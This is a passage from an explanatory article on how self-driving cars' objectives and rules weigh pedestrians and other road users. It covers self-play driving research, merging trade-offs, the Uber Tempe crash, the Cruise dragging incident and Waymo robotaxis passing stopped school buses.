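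The reward has no term for anyone else's delay or right of way. The team randomizes many of the reward's weights, so traffic includes cautious and reckless drivers. The penalty for a collision at 36 km/h is between 1 and 4 points, and for the most reckless drivers, reaching a single waypoint earns enough to offset it.

The cars still learned behaviour that looked considerate, including merging in turn, resolving gridlock and taking unprotected left turns. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes into one. Early in training, only cars on the right got through, and those in the leftmost lane usually failed, but by about 90 million km of training every car got through reliably. This is the best evidence that a reward for the car's own trip can be enough, but the test recorded whether each car got past, not how long it waited.

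Self-play works well here because the cars can obstruct one another. A car that never gives way ends up in a crash or a jam, which lowers its own return. A pedestrian who waits at the kerb doesn't obstruct the car, so it loses nothing by driving past, however many times they meet.

The training also includes nobody waiting on a sidewalk to cross. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues represent pedestrians and cyclists as smaller road users, down to 0.8 metres long and wide, controlled by the same network and equations of motion as the cars. Every road user starts on the road, gets a goal somewhere on the map and loses points for leaving the roadway, so a simulated pedestrian is in effect a tiny car in a traffic lane.

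The policy still did very well on standard tests it had never trained on. In nuPlan's 1,118 scenes with reactive traffic, it scored 93.8, compared with 90.6 for CaRL, the planner trained mainly on route completion. It had 15 collisions in those scenes, all of which the team judged unavoidable or caused by others. Four involved pedestrians walking into the car while it was stopped or swerving. As with CaRL, these results are weak evidence of how the car would treat real pedestrians, because nuPlan's simulated pedestrians can't react to it.

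In the simulator, the program averaged 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents, which include collisions and leaving the road. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison favours the program because all 50 road users in each simulated world ran the same policy on its most cautious collision setting, so none drove drunk or aggressively. The smallest road user was 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so the simulation included nothing the size of a pedestrian or an ordinary bicycle.

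The policy scored 0.62 on a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic. Recorded human driving scores 0.72 and a policy in which nobody moves scores 0.50, so the gap to human driving is larger than it first appears. For this test, the team also controlled pedestrians with a simple rule that makes them give way to cars. Each pedestrian keeps walking at the recorded initial speed and heading, and stops if a collision with a vehicle is less than half a second away.

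Some cars would also score better by running long red lights than by waiting. The training algorithm discounts later points by 0.1% per 0.3-second step, so a 10-second wait reduces the value of everything that follows by about 3%, and a one-minute wait by about 18%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore capped the lights at 10 seconds, and report that the trained cars also waited at longer lights in other tests. The team also removed the time penalty while a car is stationary, which made the cars more likely to wait. Both changes help people crossing on a signal.

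Later work has looked harder at these gaps:

- *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It adds a reward for resembling a model of human driving.
- *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) likewise mixes in some human driving.
- *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and gave every road user the same dynamics.
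- *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach, with a view to driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. Its models fell short of the original's performance, and it examines which traffic rules they learned and where they departed from human driving.
- *SHRED* (2026) trains vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together, with separate movements, goals and rewards for each.

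The last of these could at least produce realistic pedestrians. But rewarding a pedestrian for her own trip shapes how she walks, and the car would still need an incentive to let her cross.

### Who the others are

A designer who includes other people's interests in the reward must decide whose to count. Poots counts one driver ahead and one behind. Suppose that cutting in saves the car 3 seconds and delays the driver behind by 2, and that her braking also delays each of the four cars following her by 2. At 45°, a car that counts only that driver's delay cuts in, because 3 is more than 2. If it adds up all five delays, it waits, because 10 is more than 3. If it averages them, it cuts in, because the average is only 2. Adding them up seems fairest here, but a large enough total on one side can justify stranding a single driver, as the ramp experiment showed.

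In part of their training, Hu and colleagues combine each car's individual reward, weighted 0.7, with a joint reward for all the cars in the scene, weighted 0.3. They also vary the collision penalty with right of way, so a merging car loses more than the main-road car it hits. Unlike a flat collision penalty, this puts a traffic rule into the reward, but it applies only after a crash, so a merging car that forces its way in without contact is not penalized for ignoring right of way. Their stated aim is to "exploit" other drivers' willingness to cooperate.

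None of the merging studies include pedestrians, which is understandable on a highway. The formula could include them, and Poots cites work by Crosato and colleagues that uses social value orientation to vary how a car treats pedestrians. But the formula would need a different account of what pedestrians want. A large gap and a matching speed don't matter to someone crossing the street, who may care more about seeing early that the car will stop.

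Even for drivers, the estimates are unreliable. Poots assumed what surrounding drivers prefer, while Schwarting and colleagues learned it from recorded driving. Learning from behaviour can correct a designer's guesses, but the resulting estimates can reflect habit rather than need. A driver who speeds up to close a gap seems to value her time highly, while one who brakes politely seems hardly to mind the delay. A car that gives weight to those estimates will tend to yield to the pushy driver and cut in on the polite one.

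Predicting someone's orientation has a similar effect, even when the estimate is right. An egoistic car that can recognize prosocial drivers can predict who will brake for it. In the psychological studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial and 40% are individualistic, so the car would meet many prosocial drivers. In the invented merge, each would lose 5 seconds by braking.

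A considerate car can hold itself up if it compares only the gap it faces with the next one. Suppose merging now would delay another driver by 5 seconds, while waiting for the next gap would delay the car by 3. At 45°, where the car weighs both delays equally, it waits. If it faces the same choice at every gap, then after 20 gaps it has waited a minute to save one driver 5 seconds, and has held up the queue behind it too. A planner that looked further ahead would merge at once, because it would compare the other driver's 5 seconds with the car's own 60.

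Looking ahead doesn't help against drivers who learn that the car always gives way and close the gap on purpose, just as pedestrians can step out in front of a car they know will stop. Schwarting and colleagues note that conservative automated cars are vulnerable to aggressive drivers, and suggest that a car could become more competitive while merging, as the human drivers in their data did. They also suggest that the user could set the angle, which would let the passenger, who gains from every second saved, decide how much weight the car gives to other people's time.

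## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Business Insider, she was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with an autonomous vehicle. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

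Uber's engineers set the car's driving rules and limits, and the system is not reported to have used a learned reward. Its objective therefore has to be inferred from those rules and limits, especially the ones for when the car could brake hard.

### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, with one operator behind the wheel. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the left, at a place with no crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away.

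| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle or unknown, alternating | along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane |
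| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around Herzberg on the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency, but it held back emergency braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterward. The car had slowed slightly before impact only because it was preparing for a right turn at the next intersection.

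### Why the software didn't expect her to cross

The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It gave pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a person's path across the road from her speed and direction if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

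Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions. A few positions are enough to predict the path of someone walking steadily across a road, and the sensors had recorded plenty. But after each change the software had only one position to use, so it couldn't calculate the speed and direction it needed to predict her path.

Leaving jaywalking out of the software would have kept the car from slowing down for people who stand near the road and never cross, like the man at the kerb in the earlier example. The NTSB doesn't give this as Uber's reason, and the omission may have been an oversight. Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included motorized dummies that simulated jaywalkers.

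Up to this point, the crash is mainly a perception fault, because the car would have acted differently with a correct picture of the scene. Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history and allowed for jaywalking. The simulated car recognized a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash it had already studied, but with that much warning the car wouldn't have needed to brake hard.

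### What the braking rules did

In the last 1.2 seconds, the software had the essentials right. It still called her a bicycle, but it placed her in the car's path and knew that a collision was imminent. What the car did next followed from its rules:

1. An emergency is a situation in which avoiding a collision requires braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g, or 71% of the acceleration of gravity) or a jerk above 5 m/s³.
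2. In an emergency, the car suppresses braking for one second while it checks the hazard and looks for another path, or until the operator takes over. It gives the operator no alert when this second begins.
3. If the hazard is still there after one second, and braking within the limits would prevent the collision, the car brakes as hard as the limits allow.
4. If braking within the limits would not prevent the collision, the car sounds an alert and slows gradually.

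Under the fourth rule, a car that can't avoid hitting someone makes no serious attempt to hit them at a lower speed. A reward function that gives every collision the same penalty likewise gives the car no reason to do so. The third rule could seldom have helped, because a hazard that already requires too much braking will usually require even more a second later, unless it has moved or was a false detection.

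The limits also affected which collisions counted as avoidable. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures puts the car about 70 feet from Herzberg when it detected the emergency. From 43 mph, stopping takes about 87 feet at 0.71 g, but about 68 feet at 0.92 g, the average deceleration police found this car could achieve on that road. Braking force takes a moment to build up, so full braking might not have stopped the car in time, but it would have made any impact much slower.

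The jerk limit mattered about as much as the one-second wait. At 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s², and this one had 1.2 seconds before impact. By the same rough calculation, if it had started braking at once, it would have hit her at more than 30 mph, or at less than 25 mph with the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash. LeTS-Drive's collision penalty rises with the square of the speed, so it would be less than half as large at 25 mph as at 39 mph, and a car with that objective would brake even when it was certain to crash.

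### False alarms and missed hazards

Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because it worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that didn't exist. Engineers told Business Insider that the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for obstacles. An Uber spokesperson denied this and said the cars stopped for actual branches.

A needless hard stop can itself cause a crash. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents over the previous year and a half, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those followed needless braking. But anyone looking at this record, which included no collisions with pedestrians, would have seen rear-end crashes as the everyday danger.

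The choice can be written as a simple rule. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, M the harm of failing to brake for a real one and F the harm of braking for a false one, the car should brake when

$$p\,M>(1-p)\,F$$

If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the car should brake whenever the chance that a pedestrian is really there exceeds about 0.1%. Waiting can still be worthwhile if another look would show whether someone is there and leave enough road to stop. In Tempe, the one-second wait used up about 60 of the remaining 70 feet.

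The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking could be reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining this with a design that did not brake when braking could only make a crash less severe, because the combination left the operator as the only protection. There were also milder ways to handle the uncertainty, such as braking moderately during the check.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. It did so for technical reasons unrelated to ride smoothness. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize between commands from the two systems. But switching off Volvo's system left pedestrians without a backup that could brake harder than Uber's software would.

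Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its results are probably optimistic. But Thatcham Research in the UK also recreated the crash on a closed course, using a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

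In Volvo's simulation, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software identified the emergency. Most of the difference in outcome would therefore have come from how the two systems responded to the danger rather than how early they identified it.

### Ride smoothness as a proxy

Smoothness is a sensible proxy for good driving because competent drivers rarely need to brake hard and passengers dislike hard braking. It is also easy to measure on every trip. But braking hard for a shadow produces the same jerk as braking hard for a person, so a smoothness score penalizes both. A developer can improve the score by making the software better at distinguishing people from shadows, or just by making the car react less.

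Business Insider reported later in 2018 that Uber's engineers had been under pressure to make the car's ride smoother. It spoke to seven current and former employees, mostly unnamed, and saw internal emails and documents. In November 2017, the product team asked engineers to develop "rider-experience metrics" and allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a demonstration planned for the end of the year. Leaders of the self-driving division were also preparing a ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Employees said that, because the software was so immature, making the ride smoother meant having the car ignore some of what it detected.

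Two days after the product team's document, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. Business Insider concluded that they did so partly to impress Khosrowshahi. In the email, the engineers said that sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator didn't take over in time and other drivers weren't paying attention. This safety explanation matches what Uber told the NTSB. The timing suggests a link to the demonstration, and the engineers may have had both reasons, but the evidence doesn't establish that the demonstration caused the change.

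Uber had trouble with another proxy, the number of miles its cars drove without human help. It acknowledged in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". An operator who takes control to avoid a possible crash lowers this figure, so operators may hesitate to take over. The NTSB notes a similar criticism of California's requirement that developers report every time their system disengages. A developer can report fewer disengagements by letting the system keep driving in riskier situations.

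Unlike the blocked ramp, the crash was not an example of reward hacking, because people were responding to the measures and no program had been trained to maximize them. It shows that a limit meant to prevent needless braking can also keep a car from braking when it should. Nobody has published how many false alarms the suppression stopped, so we can't tell whether it saved more people than it harmed.

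### The operator and the company

The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her account was streaming a television show the whole time. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the previous lap, on the stretch where the crash later happened. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, which would probably have been enough.

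The NTSB found that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision contributed to the crash, as did its failure to guard against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

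The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and rarely reviewed the video from its in-car cameras, but it still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year and fired nine. Uber therefore knew that its operators were sometimes distracted, yet its braking rules made them the main safeguard in an emergency. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that a manager raised concerns about safety and poorly vetted backup drivers days before the crash.

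In *Death By Uber 4*, Green calls it inexplicable that the NTSB named the operator as the probable cause after explaining that such a dull task inevitably erodes attention. The objection has some merit, because Uber could foresee the lapse and had removed the second person who might have caught it. But the operator was breaking a rule she knew. Either an attentive operator or better path prediction would probably have prevented the crash, so no single cause explains it.

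### What changed, and the criminal case

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. Khosrowshahi later told staff that "we have screwed up", as Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* reports. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had changed most of the design choices that mattered in Tempe:

- The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
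- It kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed.
- It no longer suppressed emergency braking, and it braked even if that would only soften a crash.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency.
- Each car carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

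Uber also set up a separate safety department. Some of the changes were planned before the crash, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but the cars were now driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. A car at that speed can stop in about a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so far fewer situations call for hard braking. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the new rules would have worked on the road in Tempe.

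Prosecutors did not charge Uber, as Streetsblog California (2019) reported. In 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

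## The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Unlike Uber's car in Tempe, which the company's rules had kept from braking hard, Cruise's car did brake, but its software then began a manoeuvre meant to clear the traffic lane.

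Most of the evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned and published together (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported on what the company told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent wrote a technical analysis. Stanford CIS (2024), a Stanford center for internet law, notes that the technical analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines from both documents and advises readers to assume that the documents show Cruise in the best possible light.

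### Two collisions

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---:|---|
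| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is moving at 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has reached 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the car is 21.5 feet from where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
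| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A wheel fault triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. Koopman argues that this was inconsistent with California's traffic rules, which require drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is needed to keep that person safe.

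The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But it checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, so it didn't prepare for the crash in the next lane.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her. It also said the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is harder to accept, because by Exponent's own calculation a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented any contact, and the Nissan hit her about two seconds before that command was needed.

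### Why the car moved again

After a collision, the software chose between staying put and pulling over. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the purpose as minimizing "safety risks and other disruption". The choice depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this crash, the software went wrong in several steps:

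1. The car's own body blocked most of the view of its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Just before impact, the lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane.
2. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.
3. For a side impact, it chose to stop in the outermost lane, where a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.
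4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. The software rejected the location and drove on.

When choosing its response, the software treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or another large object as a possible pedestrian, and its rules still allowed the car to pull over after a side impact with one. The second movement therefore did not result from a failure to recognize the woman as a person.

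The car stopped the second time because its software treated a difference in wheel speed as a fault. The woman's body was resisting the car's movement, which made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others. Exponent says this triggered an immediate stop, but Koopman found that the stopping mode slows the car gradually, which fits the three seconds the car took to stop. If the software had not detected a fault, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet. The woman's lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them.

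### Stop at once or leave the lane

Cruise's car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, the required fallback for a car that can't continue its trip. Koopman notes that the engineering standard defines this condition only as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the stop need not be the least dangerous option, despite the name. A car can meet the definition by stopping in its lane or by driving to the kerb and stopping there.

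For mechanical and software faults, Cruise chose how a car would stop based on how well it could still drive. A car with a moderate fault pulled over. One with a more serious fault slowed gradually while avoiding places such as intersections, and one that had lost its main driving system stopped quickly in its lane. This is sensible when the fault is in the car itself, because a car that can still drive can look for a safer place to stop.

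After a collision, even a car that works perfectly may need to stay where it is. If another vehicle scrapes its side on a fast road with nobody on foot nearby, the car should usually leave the lane, where traffic could hit it from behind and an ambulance might need to pass. On a railway crossing, moving is urgent. But if the car has hit a pedestrian or cyclist, it should stay still until somebody has found that person. NHTSA warns in its recall notice that moving again can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

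### How sure the car must be before it moves

The software may not be able to tell whether someone is under the car. An invented example shows how small the chance of a trapped person has to be before moving is acceptable. In this example, blocking a lane for one minute counts as 1 point of harm and dragging a person counts as 10,000. The car can pull over at once, wait 20 minutes for a crew to look underneath, or wait one minute for a remote assistant to check the video. The assistant misses a trapped person 1 time in 20.

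| Avoidable harm if the car | Someone is underneath | Nobody is underneath |
|---|---:|---:|
| pulls over at once | 10,000 | 0 |
| waits for a crew | 0 | 20 |
| waits for remote assistance | 500 | 1 |

If q is the probability that someone is underneath, pulling over at once is worse than waiting for a crew when

$$10{,}000\,q>20\,(1-q)$$

or when q is above about 0.2%, which is 1 in 500. Remote assistance lowers the limit much further, because it takes only a minute. Pulling over without asking is then the best choice only if q is below about 0.01%. Above 3.7%, the assistant's mistakes matter more than the longer delay, so the car should wait for the crew.

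These limits depend on the road. Suppose that waiting even a minute on a fast highway carries a 1 in 50 chance of a second crash as harmful as dragging someone. That adds a 200-point penalty to waiting for remote assistance, whether or not anyone is underneath, so pulling over at once is better whenever q is below about 2%.

The speed limit on the San Francisco street was 25 mph, and the car had just hit a possible pedestrian and lost track of her. An estimate below 1 in 500 for the chance that she was under the car would be hard to defend. Even if the collision had really been a side impact, she could have fallen with an arm or a leg under the car.

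### The misjudged impact and the rule that acted on it

If the software had correctly identified a frontal impact, it would have ordered an emergency stop. Exponent therefore names the misjudged impact as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. On this account, the crash was mainly a perception fault.

But the fallback rule made that fault far more harmful. It let the car move based on one uncertain judgement, a twentieth of a second after stopping, with no further check for a person. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The driver could have done this without knowing which side of the car had been hit.

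Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to notes from an internal interview, one of them saw the woman flung onto the hood and could hear the bumps. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance would have been justified regardless of public pressure to keep roads clear. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, published later that year, adds that a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging.

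Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic influenced the design of the pullover response. No published document confirms this, and Exponent's account of how Cruise justified its choice of pullover areas is blacked out. Clearing the lane can also prevent crashes, so traffic flow was probably not the only reason for the response. Still, the recall filing shows that Cruise designed it to limit disruption as well as danger.

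Pulling over could have saved the drivers behind the car a few minutes, but it injured the woman underneath. Unlike many of the simulated rewards, Cruise's rule accounted for delays to other drivers, but it did not require the car to make sure first that nobody was trapped. Such a requirement would have added little to congestion, because collisions with pedestrians are rare. By Cruise's count, this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles.

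### The recall

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the fleet's overall record didn't justify doing so. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Such crashes were rare, which was a reason to expect few more of them, but also a reason to accept a more cautious rule, since the cars would seldom have had to use it.

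Cruise kept its driverless cars running for another three weeks. In November, it recalled the collision software in all 950 of them and said the update would have kept the car stationary in this crash. Cruise didn't explain in the filing whether the new software was better at locating an impact or less likely to move the car after one. Better detection would have prevented this mistake, but a more cautious rule would also protect people whom the sensors miss in other ways.

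### What Cruise told regulators

Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. Staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed it rather than describe it themselves. The internet connection kept failing during the meetings with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned from another agency that the car had moved again.

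Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. Its press team kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, hours after senior managers knew otherwise. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no proof that anyone meant to mislead them. The firm interviewed Cruise's employees and contractors but not the regulators, so this finding relies on one side's account.

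On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service with immediate effect, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The order cited the company's omission and the risk that its cars might not respond safely in a crash involving a pedestrian. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

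The penalties that followed were for the incomplete disclosure. Cruise offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle, and the commission approved a $112,500 settlement in June 2024. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty that September. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

Cruise resumed driving in May 2024 with human supervision, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). In December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved its automated driving work to privately owned cars.

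## Robotaxis at crosswalks and stopped school buses

Investigators could use detailed logs to work backwards from the impact in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes. But a car can also fail to yield to a pedestrian without hitting her. Waymo reports that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, yet they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and people trying to use a crosswalk. Crash counts include these incidents only when they end in a collision.

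### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

When an American school bus lets children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a folding stop sign on its left side. Other drivers must stop and wait until the signals go off, with some exceptions for divided roads. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around a bus with its signals on. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month (Michigan Public, 2025).

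The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check recordings from its bus cameras. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, says no bus driver had reported a Waymo car. But the recordings showed that Waymo cars had illegally passed the district's buses 20 times since classes began in August.

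Waymo updated its software on November 17 and in December announced a recall that formally covered the update, on 3,067 vehicles by the NTSB's count. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company had found a software problem that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around buses, and it declined the district's request to suspend service while children were travelling to and from school.

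Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses. On December 1, one drove past a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Two more cars passed buses on January 12 and 14, and one of those buses was on a special-needs route. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the district's total at 24 by mid-January. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gives 23 for Austin and another nine for Atlanta since May 2025. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that at least four of the Austin passes came after the November update.

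### The child behind the bus

The law protects a child who might step out, even if the driver can't see one. A bus hides anyone walking close in front of it, and children who have learned that its signals stop traffic have less reason to look. According to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026), a lawyer for the Austin district wrote that one Waymo car passed moments after a student had crossed in front of it, "while the student was still in the road".

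An objective that penalizes only predicted collisions can lead a car to pass a stopped school bus. With the values from the invented crosswalk, each second saved earns 1 point and a collision loses 1,000,000. If a bus stops for 30 seconds, the road looks empty, and the software estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a hidden child, the expected penalty for passing is 10 points. The time saved earns 30 points, so the car passes.

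With the same numbers, the car yielded at the crosswalk, where stopping took only 6 seconds. A longer wait gives the car more reason to go, even though the children are no safer. Raising the penalty to 4,000,000 would keep the car stopped for 30 seconds but not for 50, whereas the traffic law requires it to wait however long the bus takes.

No published document shows that Waymo's software trades time against risk in this way. Such an objective could make a car stop and then drive on, but the car could also do this because its software lost track of the stop arm or classified the bus as parked.

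A crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, shows how little time a car has to react to a child who was hidden from view. No school bus was involved. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, summarized in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a student got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road between that car and the one ahead. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries.

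Waymo says that its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. It estimates from its own model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The car may well have reacted better than a person could, but the comparison doesn't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed. Blad notes that other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and that NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools at drop-off time.

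If the car had slowed to 15 mph because children were nearby, it might not have touched her. Braking at a given strength over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6², or 253. The square root of 253 is about 16, so by this rough estimate, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car that started at just under 16 mph.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

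According to the NTSB, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on January 12. The morning was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

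This was mainly an operations fault, because the car would presumably have stayed put if the agent had answered correctly. But the design made the mistake more dangerous. Waymo's cars can reject a remote assistant's suggestion, according to CNN (2026), so the designers could have required more than one person's "No" before a car that had already stopped in front of a bus could move. As with the Cruise car that pulled over, moving by mistake could do far more harm than waiting a little longer.

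### Did the software change work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that it covers 2,895 vehicles. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, but the public doesn't know the total.

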